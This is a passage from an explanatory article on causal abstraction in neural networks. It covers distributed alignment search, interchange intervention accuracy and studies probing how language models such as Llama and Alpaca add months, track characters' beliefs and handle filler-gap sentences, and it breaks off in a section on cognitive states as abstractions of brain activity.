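Both units depend on both inputs, so neither unit alone stores x₁. For inputs of 1 and 1, the activations are about 1.28 and 0.60. To change the stored value of x₁ to 0 and keep x₂ at 1, a researcher must change both activations, to 0.34 and 0.94. Copying only Y₁ from a run with inputs of 0 and 0 would give activations of 0 and 0.60. These correspond to inputs of about −0.20 and 0.56, which the model never receives.

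We can solve this by rotating the activations back before looking for groups. The rotation is an alignment map, a reversible function that re-describes the low-level states. In the new coordinates, one number stores x₁ and the other stores x₂, so we can intervene on either separately. A researcher rotates the activations, swaps in one coordinate from a source run, rotates the result back and lets the model continue. A method called distributed alignment search can learn a suitable rotation. Geiger, Ibeling and colleagues call the reversible function a bijective translation, and use "alignment" for the groups and their maps.

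For the general definition, let φ be an alignment map and φ(L) the low-level model in the new description. To compute the next values of φ(L), we undo φ, apply the old rules and apply φ again. Because φ is reversible, the new description loses no information, and Geiger, Ibeling and colleagues prove that it always satisfies the central condition. Given a class of permitted alignment maps, such as rotations, H is an abstraction of L under an alignment map if H is a constructive abstraction of φ(L) for some φ in the class. Geiger, Harding and Icard propose defining implementation this way, so that a system implements an algorithm if the algorithm is an abstraction of the system under an alignment map, for a suitable class of maps.

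An intervention in the new description may be complicated in the old one. An ordinary intervention fixes a unit at a constant, but this one may replace the unit's rule with a different rule. Geiger, Ibeling and colleagues therefore require such interventions to behave like ordinary ones. Interventions on different variables must have the same result in either order, and two successive interventions on the same variable must have the same result as the second alone. Fixing one digit of a number meets both requirements, even though the digit is only part of a variable. Flipping a bit fails the second, because flipping it twice restores the original value, while flipping it once does not.

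### When the match is imperfect

A trained network rarely satisfies the condition exactly. To measure how close it comes, researchers have to decide how to compare the two results of an intervention, how likely each intervention is, and how to summarise the comparisons in one number. These choices can change the conclusion considerably.

Geiger, Ibeling and colleagues give the example of a model that adds two numbers and a simpler model that adds only multiples of ten. Each number is rounded down to a multiple of ten before it goes into the simpler model. For 8 and 7, the detailed model gives 15, which rounds down to 10, but the simpler model adds 0 and 0 to get 0. The results differ by 10 whenever the final digits add up to 10 or more. If all final digits are equally likely, this happens 45% of the time, so the average error is 4.5. An earlier definition, by Beckers, Frederick Eberhardt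 and Halpern, uses the largest error instead, which is 10.

For networks, the usual measure is interchange intervention accuracy, the share of interchange interventions after which the network's output matches the high-level model's. If the base and the source are always the same input, this is the share of inputs for which the network and the high-level model give the same output without any intervention.

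The misprinted version of the hand-built network would be an approximate case. With weights of +0.99, it would be wrong only when both pairs differ, so it would get 12 of the 16 inputs right. Its accuracy under interchange interventions on B1 would also be 75%, if every base and source were equally likely. But a circuit that answers "yes" only when both pairs match would fit the network exactly, and a reader could not tell from the equality circuit's 75% score that this better description existed.

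### What the theory leaves open

The definitions relate one causal model to another, so a claim that a brain runs the equality circuit requires a causal model of the brain and can be no better than that model. A network comes with its low-level model, but researchers still have to decide which interventions count. For example, suppose we treat any positive value of d₁₂ as "different" and set H₁ to 200 and H₂ to 0 in the hand-built network, while the second pair differs by 1. Both pairs then count as different, but the output is 199 − 0.99 × 201 = 0.01, which means "no". The circuit is therefore strictly true of the network if we count only activations that some input produces, but not if we count this intervention.

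Causal abstraction also has more than one definition. *Causal and Compositional Abstraction* (Lorenz and Tull, 2026) restates many of them in category theory, the mathematics of processes and how they combine, and notes that researchers have not agreed on which definition suits which situation. The paper also proposes a stricter relation, in which each rule of the high-level model must correspond to its own part of the low-level model. Constructive abstraction requires only that interventions have matching effects in the two models.

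The hardest choice is which alignment maps to allow. Geiger, Harding and Icard describe another circuit that solves the equality task. One variable, D1, records whether the first pair matches. Another, D2, computes the final answer directly from all four inputs, and the output copies D2. No single variable records whether the second pair matches, but it matches exactly when D1 equals D2. So a reversible map that keeps D1 and replaces D2 with whether D1 equals D2 turns this circuit into the original one. Holding B1 at 1 in the original then corresponds to fixing D1 at 1 and changing D2's rule so that it computes whether A3 equals A4.

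If the class of allowed maps includes this one, the definition counts the second circuit as implementing the original, though many people would deny that a child who used the second circuit was comparing the two faces. Rotations are a far narrower class than all reversible maps. Sutter and colleagues have proved that if any reversible map is allowed, then under certain conditions a network that solves a task implements every algorithm for it. The hand-built network does not meet those conditions, because its hidden units discard information about the inputs. No alignment map that acts only on those units could make the crosswise circuit fit, since identical activations remain identical under any map.

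## How is a psychological hypothesis tested inside a trained neural network?

Researchers can use the interchange interventions from the last section to test whether a trained network runs the equality circuit. They knew from the start which units stood for B1 and B2 in the hand-built network, but in a trained network they have to find those units and rule out other algorithms that would give the same answers.

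### From a hypothesis to a score

The procedure has five steps:

1. Write the hypothesis as a causal model.
2. Choose pairs of inputs, a base and a source, for which rival hypotheses predict different outputs after a swap.
3. Choose a place in the network that might carry one of the model's variables, such as a group of units in one layer.
4. Perform the interchange intervention at that place.
5. Repeat this for many pairs and count how often the output matches the model's prediction.

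The second step matters because many swaps cannot distinguish between the rivals. Here the rival is the crosswise circuit from earlier, whose first variable, E1, records whether A1 equals A3. In the table, the base is always 1, 1, 0, 1, and both circuits output "no" for the base and all three sources. The last two columns show each circuit's predicted output when its first variable takes its value from the source.

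| Source | Answer without a swap | Equality circuit, B1 swapped | Crosswise circuit, E1 swapped |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0, 1, 0, 0 | No | Yes | Yes |
| 1, 0, 0, 0 | No | Yes | No |
| 0, 0, 0, 1 | No | No | Yes |

The first row is the swap from the last section, which could not distinguish the two circuits. In the second row, the source's first pair differs, so B1 becomes 0 and matches B2. E1 is 0 for both inputs, so swapping it changes nothing. In the third row, the swap changes E1 but not B1. If a group of units carries B1, the three swaps should give "yes", "yes" and "no". Across all 256 combinations of base and source, the two circuits give different outputs for exactly half.

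Tasks with more possible answers make it easier to separate hypotheses. Researchers at the Stanford AI Lab give the example of a network that adds three numbers, with 1, 3, 5 as the base and 4, 5, 6 as the source. If the chosen units carry the sum of the first two numbers, the swap should change the output from 9 to 14, because 4 + 5 replaces 1 + 3. The output should be 12 if the units carry the sum of the last two numbers, but also if they carry only the first number, so even here one pair of inputs is not enough to tell those two hypotheses apart.

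The score is the interchange intervention accuracy, or IIA. For a single high-level variable, it is

IIA = (1/n²) Σ_b Σ_s [N(b, s) = H(b, s)],

where n is the number of possible inputs, and the sums cover every base b and every source s. N(b, s) is the network's output for b when the chosen activations come from s. H(b, s) is the high-level model's output for b when the matching variable comes from s. The square brackets count 1 if the two outputs are equal and 0 if they are not. With k variables, each taking its value from its own source, the average covers nᵏ⁺¹ combinations. Researchers usually estimate it from a random sample, because there are too many combinations to try.

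We have to compare the score with what a wrong hypothesis would get. If some units carry exactly B1, the claim that they carry E1 will still score 50%, because the two circuits agree on half of the swaps. A score of 50% on a yes-or-no task like this one is therefore no better than guessing.

Researchers should also swap several variables at once. If a network performs the same calculation three times and outputs the majority result, replacing any one of the three results would never change the output, so single swaps would suggest that none of them matters.

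### Why single units are not enough

The hardest step is choosing where in the network to look for a variable. A layer of 32 units contains about 600 million different groups of 16. *Finding Alignments Between Interpretable Causal Variables and Distributed Neural Representations* (Geiger, Wu and colleagues, 2023) estimates that testing them all would take about 19 years, at about one second per group. Researchers can narrow the search by decoding, which means training a small model to predict the variable from the activations. But decoding only suggests where to look, since later layers may not use the information it finds.

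Even an exhaustive search would fail if no group of units carried the variable by itself. Geoffrey Hinton, James McClelland and David Rumelhart described this possibility in 1986. In a distributed representation, the network represents each thing with a pattern across many units, and each unit takes part in many patterns. Paul Smolensky argued the same year that such a network may be easier to understand if we describe its activity in new coordinates, each combining many units.

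### Learning the rotation

Distributed alignment search, or DAS, looks for such coordinates automatically. Researchers choose a layer and apply a rotation R to its activations, which gives as many coordinates as there are units. Each coordinate is a weighted sum of all the units' activations. They reserve some coordinates for B1 and some for B2, and may leave others unassigned. To swap B1, they replace the base's B1 coordinates with the source's and rotate the result back, as in the last section.

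At first R is arbitrary, so the outputs after these swaps often differ from the high-level model's predictions. Researchers measure this error and reduce it by gradient descent, which adjusts R in many small steps. Networks normally learn their weights this way, but here the weights stay fixed. Researchers still have to choose the layer and the number of coordinates for each variable.

Geiger and colleagues illustrate the idea with a two-unit network much like the tilted "and" model from the last section. The network computes "and" correctly, but copying just one unit can give the wrong answer. A rotation of two units has only one angle to choose, and rotating the coordinates by 20 degrees in the right direction makes every swap give the predicted result.

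Geiger, Ibeling and colleagues doubt that rotations will be enough for every network, and consider this an empirical question. Non-linear maps can find more than rotations can, but Sutter and colleagues' proof suggests that they may find too much.

### The hierarchical equality experiment

The first experiments with DAS included a test of the equality circuit. Geiger and colleagues represented each object by a list of random numbers and trained small networks with three layers of 16 or 32 ReLU units each. After training on 1.92 million examples, the networks answered every test question correctly, even though the objects were new.

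They then compared three algorithms that also solve the task perfectly. The first was the equality circuit, with a variable for each pair's relation. The second had a variable only for the first pair's relation and computed the rest in the final step. The third stored the first object and made all the comparisons in the final step. For each algorithm, they trained rotations on 640,000 examples of swaps and reported the best of three attempts.

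The table gives the highest IIA for each algorithm across all the network sizes and numbers of coordinates tested. The last two columns are for ordinary groups of units in the first layer. One comes from a search through blocks of neighbouring units, and the other from the assignment of units closest to the best rotation.

| Variables in the algorithm | Rotation, layer 1 | Rotation, layer 2 | Rotation, layer 3 | Blocks of units, layer 1 | Units closest to the rotation, layer 1 |
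|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Both relations | 100% | 67% | 53% | 60% | 73% |
| First relation only | 99% | 65% | 50% | 64% | 60% |
| First object | 52% | 55% | 52% | 50% | 46% |

The equality circuit matched the first layer perfectly, but only after a rotation. In the 16-unit network, the match scored 88% with one coordinate for each relation, 97% with two and 100% with eight. Scores fell in the later layers, presumably because those layers had already started to combine the two relations.

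A network that computes both relations also computes the first, so the second algorithm's 99% does not count against the equality circuit. The informative comparison is with the third algorithm, which did no better than guessing. Geiger and colleagues also checked whether the coordinates for the first relation were just storing the objects. They trained a second rotation within those coordinates to find the first object's identity, and its IIA was only 50% or 51%. This is good evidence that the network's later layers use the relation itself, at least in the form these coordinates carry.

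The evidence that no group of units would work is weaker. The search covered only 32 blocks of neighbouring units, and its scores may contain a mistake, because the same nine numbers appear in the paper's results for a different network and task. The scores for the units closest to the rotation do not have this problem, and they are also poor.

Geiger and colleagues report scores on the same swaps they used to train the rotations, which could make the scores too high. This probably made little difference, since they fitted only 120 angles, for a rotation of 16 units, to 640,000 examples. They also applied DAS to untrained networks with random weights, which performed at chance on the equality task. In small networks, no rotation improved the IIA. But when the layer had far more units than the 16 numbers in the input, the IIA rose, because there was more random structure to search through.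 An IIA of 100% in a small trained network is therefore convincing, but the same score in a very large layer would need more careful checking.

### Other interventions on networks

Several related methods change activations but test different claims. Activation patching is the same operation as an interchange intervention, but researchers often use it without a high-level model, to find where a copied activation affects the output. Causal mediation analysis starts from a change in the input and measures how much of its effect passes through a chosen part of the network. In the equality task, a researcher could change one face and let only the units for the second pair take their new values, then do the reverse and keep only those units at their old values. The Stanford AI Lab describes this as causal abstraction with a chain of three variables, consisting of the input, the chosen part and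 the output. In causal scrubbing, which Lawrence Chan and colleagues proposed in 2022, researchers replace activations only with ones that their hypothesis treats as equivalent. If the hypothesis is right, the output should stay about the same. To test the equality circuit, they could replace the activations for two matching diamonds with those for two matching squares. Causal scrubbing is good at exposing details that a hypothesis wrongly ignores, but a hypothesis on which every detail of the input matters will always pass, because it allows no replacements. Interchange interventions with a high-level model also test whether the output changes when it should.

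### Training a network to follow a causal model

The training method in DAS comes from interchange intervention training, an earlier technique that changes the network itself (Geiger, Wu and colleagues, 2022, *Inducing Causal Structure for Interpretable Neural Networks*). Researchers decide in advance which units should carry each variable. They then perform swaps, compare the network's outputs with the high-level model's predictions, and adjust the network's weights to reduce the error, usually while also training the network on its ordinary task. If the error on the swaps falls to zero, the high-level model is a causal abstraction of the network.

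Their smallest example shows why correct answers alone do not guarantee this. With inputs p and q, two units compute

H₁ = 0.45p + 0.05q  
H₂ = 0.05p + 0.50q

and the network answers "true" if their sum is above 1. It computes "and" perfectly, since inputs of 1 and 1 give 1.05 and every other input gives less than 1. The hypothesis is that H₁ carries p and H₂ carries q. If the base is 0, 1 and the source is 1, 0, swapping p should give "true". But copying H₁ gives 0.45 + 0.50 = 0.95, so the network answers "false". Each unit also carries a little of the other input, and the network needs that small contribution to pass the threshold. There are 16 pairs of inputs for each unit, so 32 swaps in all. Six of them fail, which gives an IIA of 26/32, or 81.25%. After one training step, the IIA was 100%, and the network still gave the right answer to every ordinary input.

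Geiger and colleagues then tried the technique on larger networks. In one task, the input was a square of four handwritten digits. The top-left digit determined which of the other three was the correct answer. If it was a 4, 5 or 6, for example, the answer was the bottom-left digit. Some digits never appeared in some positions during training, so the test showed whether the network had learned the general rule.

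| Training | Correct answers in the test | IIA in the test |
|---|---|---|
| Ordinary | 0% | 20.6% |
| Ordinary, plus new images made by swapping digits | 90.9% | 92.0% |
| Interchange intervention training | 93.9% | 94.9% |
| The same, but with no swaps between positions | 0.1% | 16.9% |

Interchange intervention training worked far better than ordinary training, but most of the improvement seems to come from the added information that a digit means the same thing in every position. The method failed almost completely without swaps between positions. Swapping digits in the images themselves supplied much the same information and worked nearly as well.

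The benefit was clearer in a task about whether one sentence follows from another. Training on extra examples gave a network perfect accuracy but a very low IIA, while interchange intervention training brought both close to 100%. In a third task, networks followed instructions to reach an object on a grid. Interchange intervention training raised the share of correct action sequences from 42% to 66% on a test with new combinations involving size, but only from 0% to 0.3% on routes in a new direction.

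Interchange intervention training is useful for building networks that learn from data but keep a structure researchers understand. A psychologist could use it to build a theory's variables into a network and then see what the theory predicts for realistic images or sentences. Researchers could also use such networks to check whether a method like DAS finds variables they know are there. But the training forces the algorithm on a network, so success does not show that the network would have found the algorithm by itself, which is what the equality experiment tested.

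### Searching without a hypothesis

All of these tests need someone to propose an algorithm first. That is easy for equality or addition, but much harder for a network that predicts how proteins fold, since researchers may not know which variables to look for. In *Unsupervised Causal Abstractions Discovery*, Saulus, Lacoste-Julien and Sridhar (2026) instead learn the high-level model from the activations.

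Saulus and colleagues' method assumes that units influence one another only through a small number of hidden factors. It learns which units determine each factor, how they combine, and which later units the factor affects. Training favours factors that make the observed activations probable, while limiting the number of connections and forbidding loops. They prove that if the assumption is correct, the model made of these factors is a causal abstraction of the units.

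Several sets of factors could still fit the same network. Only one set fits, apart from the order in which we list its factors, if we know the correct connections between units and assume that every factor has two kinds of "anchor": a unit that feeds into that factor and no other, and a unit that receives input from that factor and no other. The factors' values are less certain, because any reversible recoding of a factor could fit equally well. For example, a factor that tracks whether a number is even could use 1 for either "even" or "odd".

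In simulations where Saulus and colleagues knew the true factors, the average correlation between learned and true factors was 0.83 when the rules from units to factors or those from factors to units were linear, and 0.63 when neither set was. Correlation measures straight-line relationships, so it may understate success in the second case, where the theory allows any reversible recoding.

They also trained five networks to judge whether numbers up to a million were divisible by 6. People can do this by checking whether the last digit is even and whether the digits add up to a multiple of 3. Each network had 96 hidden units, and the researchers set the number of factors to three. On average, one factor had a correlation of 0.80 with whether the number was even. Divisibility by 3 was much less clear, scoring 0.32 on a scale from 0 to 1 that also picks up non-linear relationships. Irrelevant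 properties, such as divisibility by 5 or 7, scored at most 0.14.

The low score might mean that the method missed a variable, or that the networks used another strategy that works only for numbers up to a million. The researchers also had to choose the number of factors, and their theory assumes this number is correct. They leave it to future work to change a factor inside a network and see whether the answer changes as expected. Until then, the factor for even numbers is a promising hypothesis about these networks, and an interchange intervention would be a good way to test it.

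## What have such tests found in language models?

Wu, Geiger and colleagues (2023) say in *Interpretability at Scale* that they were the first to use methods of this kind on a large general-purpose language model. They gave Alpaca, a model with 7 billion weights, instructions such as "say yes only if it costs between 1.30 and 8.55 dollars", followed by a price. At least four algorithms answer every such question correctly. Alpaca might check the lower limit first and the upper limit in the last step, or check each limit separately and then combine the results. It might also work out the midpoint of the range and measure the price's distance from it, or store the two limits as one item and compare the price with them at the end. The highest IIA was 90% for the lower-limit check, 86% for two separate checks, 70% for the midpoint and 72% for the stored range. Random rotations scored about 50%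 for the algorithms that check limits and about 60% for the other two, so the evidence clearly favours limit checks. As in the equality experiment, the two best results are compatible. Researchers have since run similar tests of hypotheses about arithmetic, grammar and the understanding of other people's beliefs, on models with up to 405 billion weights.

A language model takes in text as a series of tokens, which are words or parts of words, and computes a probability for every possible next token. In each layer, it has a separate list of activations for every token so far. An operation called attention lets the activations at one token draw on those at earlier tokens, but not later ones. To locate a variable, researchers therefore have to choose both a layer and a token. They can also use the layers to work out the order of the steps. If swaps at a token work up to layer 20 and fail afterwards,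 the model has probably used the information by then or moved it elsewhere. Sternberg, by contrast, had to infer separate stages from reaction times.

### Adding months

To find the month six months after August, a language model could treat August as 8, add 6 to get 14, and convert 14 to February. Earlier studies suggest another method. They found that language models represent the months as points around a circle, in calendar order, so a model could get from August to February by moving half a turn. Small networks trained on clock-style arithmetic add in roughly this way.

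Feucht, Haklay and colleagues (2026), in *Arithmetic in the Wild*, tested which method Llama-3.1-8B uses. This model, from Meta, has 8 billion weights. If m is the number of the starting month and k is the number of months to add, the rival causal models are:

- Direct: R = (m + k) mod 12
- Two-step: S = m + k, then R = S mod 12

"Mod 12" means the remainder after dividing by 12, and a remainder of 0 stands for December. The two models give the same answers, but only the two-step model has a variable that distinguishes a sum of 2 from a sum of 14.

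Feucht and colleagues first used DAS to find where the model combines its inputs. For example, they took "two months after April" as the base and "six months after October" as the source, and swapped only the starting month. The answer should then be December, two months after October. Just before a block of units in layer 18, swapping the starting month or the number of months at the last token of the question worked more than 95% of the time. Just after that block, IIA fell by about 80 percentage points for the starting month and reached 100% for the answer. They found much the same pattern for weekdays, for hours on a 24-hour clock and for plain sums such as "6+8=".

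These swaps show where the calculation happens, but their results fit both causal models, since both start with a month and a number and end with an answer. To distinguish between the two, Feucht and colleagues took the coordinates that carry the result of "six months after August" and copied them into an unrelated addition problem. If the language model works in two steps, it should now output 14 (8 + 6). It output the predicted sum, or that sum plus 100, in over 60% of cases, and it never output a month. The extra 100 may arise because month questions never involve sums that large, so the copied coordinates may not determine the hundreds digit.

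The most informative cases were questions with the same answer but different sums. For example, the answer is March when the sum is 3 and when it is 15. The direct model has no variable that distinguishes these cases, yet the copied activations made Llama output different numbers. This is strong evidence that Llama had computed the whole sum.

When the researchers copied in the opposite direction, putting the result of "6+8=" into a month question, the model tended to answer "February". Such swaps gave the predicted answer at least 40% of the time for months, weekdays and hours, whereas guessing a weekday would succeed 14% of the time. For months, the swaps succeeded about as often as the model answers ordinary month questions correctly.

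The two-step model also helps explain Llama's errors. When the number to add was no larger than one full cycle, Llama answered 82% of month questions, 92% of weekday questions and 97% of hour questions correctly. Most of its errors occurred when the answer passed the end of the cycle, as in "two months after December". Feucht and colleagues took month questions that Llama had answered wrongly and copied their results into plain sums. In 63% of these interventions, the output was the correct sum, such as 30 for "twenty months after October", so Llama had often added correctly but failed to convert the sum into a month.

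Circles do have a part in the addition, but not the twelve-month circle. Llama represents a sum n as positions on several dials, with an angle of

θ = 2πn/T

on a dial with T positions. The dials have 2, 5, 10, 20, 50 and 100 positions. A sum of 14 is at position 4 on the ten-position dial and at position 0 on the two-position dial, which records whether the sum is even. The circle of months does appear at the last token, but only in layers 22 to 25, after the addition.

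Feucht and colleagues found the dials by decoding them from plain sums, then used them to change the answers to month questions. For "four months after March", turning the dials from 7 to 6 should change "July" to "June". Such interventions shifted the answers as predicted on all the tasks, but only when the researchers made the signal ten times as strong as normal. The dials they found may therefore be only part of what determines the answer.

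They also identified 28 units in layer 18, about 0.2% of the units in the block, that do most of the adding there. Setting these units to zero reduced accuracy on plain sums from 95% to 24%, while setting all the other units in the block to zero reduced it only to 86%.

Feucht and colleagues do not explain how Llama turns 14 into February. This is more puzzling because Llama does badly when asked directly for remainders after dividing by 7, 12 or 24. They also tested only one model and only forward steps, so we do not know how Llama would find the month four months before July.

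### Tracking what characters know

Developmental psychologists test whether children understand that other people can have false beliefs. In the best-known test, Sally does not see Anne move a toy, and the child has to say where Sally will look for it. In 2023, Michal Kosinski reported that the language model GPT-3 did about as well on such tests as nine-year-olds. Tomer Ullman replied that small changes to the stories made the model do much worse.

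Millière and Buckner (2024) argue in *A Philosophical Introduction to Language Models, Part II* that a model could pass the altered tests without reasoning about beliefs. Passing is good evidence of such reasoning in a child because psychologists have independent reasons to think that people reason about other minds. A language model might pass by combining patterns from its training data.

Prakash, Shapira and colleagues (2025), in *Language Models use Lookbacks to Track Beliefs*, did this with simple stories. In one, Bob fills a bottle with beer, and then Carla fills a cup with coffee. The question is what Bob or Carla believes one of the containers holds. Under the instructions, characters have beliefs only about actions they perform or can observe, and the answer is otherwise "unknown". So if nothing indicates that Bob can see Carla, the correct answer to what he believes the cup holds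 is "unknown".

Many language models could not do this reliably. The researchers studied three that could, and reported mainly on Llama-3-70B-Instruct, which has 70 billion weights. It answered 95% of questions correctly when the story did not mention who could see whom, and 92% when it did. The 8-billion-weight version scored 35% and 9%.

Prakash and colleagues propose a causal model with four steps:

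1. Number the characters, containers and drinks in order of appearance.
2. With each drink, store its own number and the numbers of its character and container.
3. When a question names a character and a container, find the drink stored with their numbers and retrieve the drink's number, D.
4. Use D to retrieve the word for the drink.

A simpler algorithm would skip D and retrieve the word directly. To test for D, the researchers used pairs of stories like these. In the base story, Bob fills the bottle with beer, and then Carla fills the cup with coffee. In the source story, Carla fills the cup first, with tea, and then Bob fills the bottle with another drink. After each story, the model is asked what Carla believes the cup contains, so the normal answers are "coffee" and "tea". The researchers then copied the activations at the last token, just before the answer, from the source run into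 the base run.

| Layers copied | Answer in the base story | Explanation |
|---|---|---|
| 34 to 52 | Beer | D changes from 2 to 1, and beer is the base story's first drink |
| After 56 | Tea | The word itself is now at the last token |

An algorithm that retrieved the word directly would answer "coffee" or "tea", but one that retrieves the drink's number would answer "beer", which is not the normal answer to either question. The prediction for "tea" held in all 80 pairs of stories, and Prakash and colleagues report that the change to "beer" was consistent across layers 34 to 52. These results are good evidence that Llama computes D.

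To test the second step, the researchers kept the same drinks but reversed the order of the two sentences. They then copied the activations at "beer" and "coffee" from this version into the same words in the base story. This gave each drink the other's numbers without changing the words. The question about Carla and the cup now matched the numbers at "beer", and the answer changed from "coffee" to "beer". This worked best in layers 33 to 38. In a further test, they found the numbers for characters and containers at the corresponding words in layers 20 to 34.

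Prakash and colleagues then added sentences such as "Bob can observe Carla's actions", which should change Bob's belief about the cup from "unknown" to "coffee". They copied activations from a story in which one character could see the other into a story in which that character could not. Copying the activations at the sentence about seeing changed the answer in layers 10 to 23. Copying those at the question and answer changed it only after layer 31. In the layers between, neither worked alone, but copying both did.

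The researchers conclude that the tokens in the question use a matching label to retrieve information from the sentence about seeing. Changing the label in only one place breaks the match. They suspect that the tokens retrieve the number of the character being observed, but they cannot confirm this with stories that have only two characters.

The evidence for steps 1 to 4 is strong, but it has less to do with belief than the task suggests. In these tests, the question was about a container the character had just filled, so the correct answer was what the container held. The same algorithm could answer "What did Carla put in the cup?", which does not mention belief. The experiment on seeing is more relevant to belief but leaves more unexplained. No character in these stories has a false belief like Sally's, since each is either right about a container or has no belief about it. Prakash and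 colleagues report that the mechanism also appears in BigToM, an existing set of less simplified stories. They warn against treating their results as evidence of conscious reasoning or sentience.

### Sentences with a missing object

In "What did she buy?", nothing follows "buy", but English speakers understand "what" as its object. Linguists call "what" the filler and the empty place after "buy" the gap. Many other constructions have a filler and a gap, including "the robot that the student made" and "The bagel, I liked". Many linguists think these constructions share an underlying mechanism despite their different forms.

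In *Causal Interventions Reveal Shared Structure Across English Filler-Gap Constructions*, Boguraev, Potts and Mahowald (2025) looked for such a mechanism in three Pythia models with 1.4 to 6.9 billion weights. In effect, they tested a causal model with one internal variable, F, which is 1 if the sentence contains a filler and 0 otherwise. F is 1 after "I know who the man liked", where the sentence can end, and 0 after "I know that the man liked", where the verb still needs an object, such as "him".

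They used DAS with a single coordinate. If **b** and **s** are the activations for the base and the source at the chosen layer and token, the intervention replaces **b** with

**b** + ((**s** − **b**) · **a**)**a**,

where **a** is the learned direction, with length 1. This changes how far the activations extend along **a** and leaves everything else alone. If **a** carries F, copying it from "I know who the man liked" into "I know that the man liked" should make a full stop more likely and "him" less likely.

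The researchers measured the size of this shift instead of IIA. Let P be the probabilities before the swap and P′ those after it. For this pair of sentences, the score is

log [P(him) / P(full stop)] + log [P′(full stop) / P′(him)].

Suppose "him" is 20 times as likely as a full stop before the swap, and a full stop is 5 times as likely as "him" afterwards. The score is log 20 + log 5 = log 100, or about 4.6 with natural logarithms. If the swap instead left "him" twice as likely as a full stop, the score would be log 20 − log 2 = log 10, or about 2.3. A positive score therefore does not mean that the swap changed which of the two was more likely, and we cannot compare these scores with IIA.

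Boguraev and colleagues tested seven constructions. They learned a direction from six and tried it on the seventh, then repeated this for each construction. In sentences with one clause, the direction had a significantly larger effect on the left-out construction than on two control tasks, at every token they tested. One control was choosing between "is" and "are" after a singular or plural subject. The other was choosing between a full stop and "him" after verbs such as "ran" and "liked", without any filler. If the direction simply made full stops more likely, it should have worked on this second control too.

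The sharing was only partial. Transfer was stronger when the fillers in both sets of sentences were people, or when both were things, a distinction that standard accounts of these constructions do not treat as important. Transfer was also weak across clauses. A direction learned from one-clause sentences had an effect at the start of two-clause sentences, where the words so far could belong to either kind, but the effect fell at the first verb and recovered by the last. A single rule for all fillers and gaps would not predict this drop.

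Boguraev and colleagues propose that models develop robust mechanisms for common constructions and reuse them for rarer ones. Directions learned from common constructions tended to transfer more widely, but the relationship was weak. Relative clauses such as "the boy who the man liked" were the most common of the seven constructions, yet their directions transferred poorly. Topicalised sentences such as "The bagel, I liked" are rare, but directions learned from the other constructions transferred little to them. Boguraev and colleagues attribute both exceptions to grammatical differences from the other constructions. This is plausible, since they found that directions generally transferred better between similar constructions, but it makes the proposal about frequency harder to test.

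Desai and Nair (2026), in *Filling in the Mechanisms*, tested that proposal more directly. They used a small language model trained on about 100 million words, roughly what an English-speaking child hears by the age of 12. They predicted that a direction learned from questions, which are common, would transfer better to topicalised sentences than one learned from topicalised sentences would transfer to questions. The table gives the average scores at the end of training, using the best layer and token for each direction.

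| Direction learned from | Tested on questions | Tested on topicalised sentences |
|---|---|---|
| Questions | 10.56 | 6.21 |
| Topicalised sentences | 7.82 | 9.79 |

Directions worked best on the construction they were learned from, but they also transferred to others. Transfer from topicalised sentences to questions was stronger than the reverse, contrary to the prediction. The two tests used different sentences, so the raw scores could be misleading, but the difference remains if we divide each score by that of a direction learned from the construction being tested. After this adjustment, directions from topicalised sentences have 74% of the effect on questions that directions from questions have, compared with 63% for transfer the other way. With further training, transfer became about equally strong both ways. The proposal about frequency therefore does not hold in general, at least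 for small models early in training.

Desai and Nair also repeated the test on copies of the model saved during training. Scores were about 0.8 after 1 million tokens and about 3 after 10 million. They exceeded 8, which Desai and Nair count as a strong effect, only after about 50 million. Children show some sensitivity to fillers and gaps by 18 months, long before they have heard that many words. Desai and Nair infer that children probably have some built-in help with language, but their model, unlike a child, learned only from text.

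In contrast, Katherine Howitt and colleagues found in 2024 that giving an older type of network extra training on one construction did not improve its performance on others. The two results could both be correct, because that study tested whether extra training carries over, while the swaps test whether a trained model uses overlapping activations for different constructions.

### Comparing the tests

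The studies differ in how many other explanations they can exclude.

| Study | Rival algorithms it separated | New kinds of input it tried |
|---|---|---|
| Wu and colleagues | Limit checks, a midpoint or a stored range | New price ranges, irrelevant text, answers of "True" and "False" |
| Feucht and colleagues | Direct or two-step addition | Swaps between plain sums and months, weekdays or hours |
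| Prakash and colleagues | Retrieving a drink's number or its word | Another set of stories |
| Boguraev and colleagues | None, but two control tasks | Constructions left out when learning the direction |
| Desai and Nair | None | Questions and topicalised sentences, each with the other's direction |

The two grammar studies located a variable and showed that several constructions partly share it. They did not test how the models compute F from the words or use it to choose the next word. A model might recognise fillers with a general rule or with a long list of cases, and either could produce a shared direction.

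Testing on new kinds of input helps rule out chance matches like those DAS found in untrained networks with large layers. Wu and colleagues applied their method to a network of Alpaca's size with random weights, which could not do the task. The method found rotations with an IIA of up to 69%, compared with 66% for always predicting the more common answer. On new kinds of input, the random network's IIA fell to zero. Alpaca's best IIA was 95% with a new price range and 83% with irrelevant text or a different answer format, almost the same as its accuracy on those questions.

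Most of these tests concern tasks that the models do well. Wu and colleagues left out price ranges that were too narrow or too wide for Alpaca to judge reliably, and Prakash and colleagues used only stories that the model answered correctly. This suits the aim of explaining an ability, but people's errors have often been the best evidence about how they do a task. The study of months is the most informative about errors, since it found the correct sum behind many wrong answers. Wu and colleagues also tried their two-check algorithm on 1,000 questions that Alpaca had got wrong, and the best IIA was still 71%. Alpaca may therefore have been using the same checks on those questions and narrowly missing the right answer.

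## Can cognitive states be treated as abstractions of brain activity?

Researchers have a complete low-level model of an artificial network, but not of a brain. In *Neuro-cognitive multilevel causal modeling*, Grosse-Wentrup, Kumar and colleagues (2024) propose a method that doesn't require one. They record an animal's neurons, group together the patterns of activity that have the same consequences, and treat each group as a cognitive state. The method adapts the idea of exact transformation, which Paul Rubenstein, Moritz Grosse-Wentrup and colleagues introduced in 2017, to brains.

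### Constitution and causation

Grosse-Wentrup and colleagues argue that brain activity constitutes thoughts and moods, although people often say it causes them. They reason that if X causes Y, it must be possible in principle to set Y without changing X. For example, if one neuron drives a second, an experimenter could hold the second neuron's voltage fixed, and the first would no longer affect it. So if a pattern of brain activity caused boredom, we could in principle relieve the boredom and leave the brain activity unchanged. Boredom would then be a process separate from the brain, which they reject because they hold that everything mental is physical.

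They compare this with the temperature of a gas, which is proportional to the average kinetic energy of its molecules. Many arrangements of fast and slow molecules give the same temperature, but nobody can change the temperature without changing the molecules' energies. The energies therefore don't cause the temperature. It is still equally true to say that the gas will ignite if its temperature rises by a certain number of degrees or if the average energy of its molecules rises by a certain amount. In the analogy, molecular energies correspond to neural states, temperature to a cognitive state and ignition to behaviour.

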